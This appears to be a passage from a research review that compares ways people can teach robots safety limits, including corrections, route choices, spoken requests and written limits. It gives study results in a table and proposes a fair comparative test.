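The system also rejects steps that differ too much from the demonstrated ones, which could prevent dangerous guesses. The demonstrations covered movements of 4 to 12 cm. The arm opened a drawer by 5.8 cm when told to open it by 5 cm, and by 8.9 cm when told 10 cm, but refused to open it by 15 cm. However, the training used 1,800 demonstrations from a simulated controller, far more than a user could give, and the researchers did not test the system with users.

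### Comparing the inputs

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), people taught a real robot either by choosing between runs or by describing in words how a run should change. The results suggest that descriptions taught the robot better and in less time, and most users preferred them, but the robot learned a reward rather than a safety limit.

There seems to be no study that compares these inputs for teaching a safety limit with the same task and the same users. The separate studies allow only a rough comparison:

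| Input | What one input provides | Tested with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in a direction | Rules out some possible limits | 15 people | The limit worked in 84% to 89% of trials, after 7 to 17 corrections on average |
| Choice of route | The chosen route is better than the others | 14 people | 78% to 89% accuracy in real rooms, but no limit |
| Better run | Which features to increase or reduce | 14 people | Satisfied after 16.5 seconds on average, but no limit |
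| Stop | A short period that contains the cause | Simulation | Failed when feedback came too early |
| Spoken request | What to change and roughly how much | 18 older adults | Successful changes, but no lasting limit |
| Limit in words | The object and the type of limit | 12 instructions | 52 of 60 attempts correct, 8 questions |

Of these inputs, corrections have the best evidence that ordinary users can teach a working limit. That evidence doesn't show that corrections work better than labels, because nobody asked the same 15 people to label runs of the drone or the arm.

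A fair test could start by measuring how close each person lets a robot come before stopping it, as Gao and colleagues did. Each person would then spend equal time on each type of input, in random order. The researchers would measure how far each learned limit was from the person's own stopping distance.
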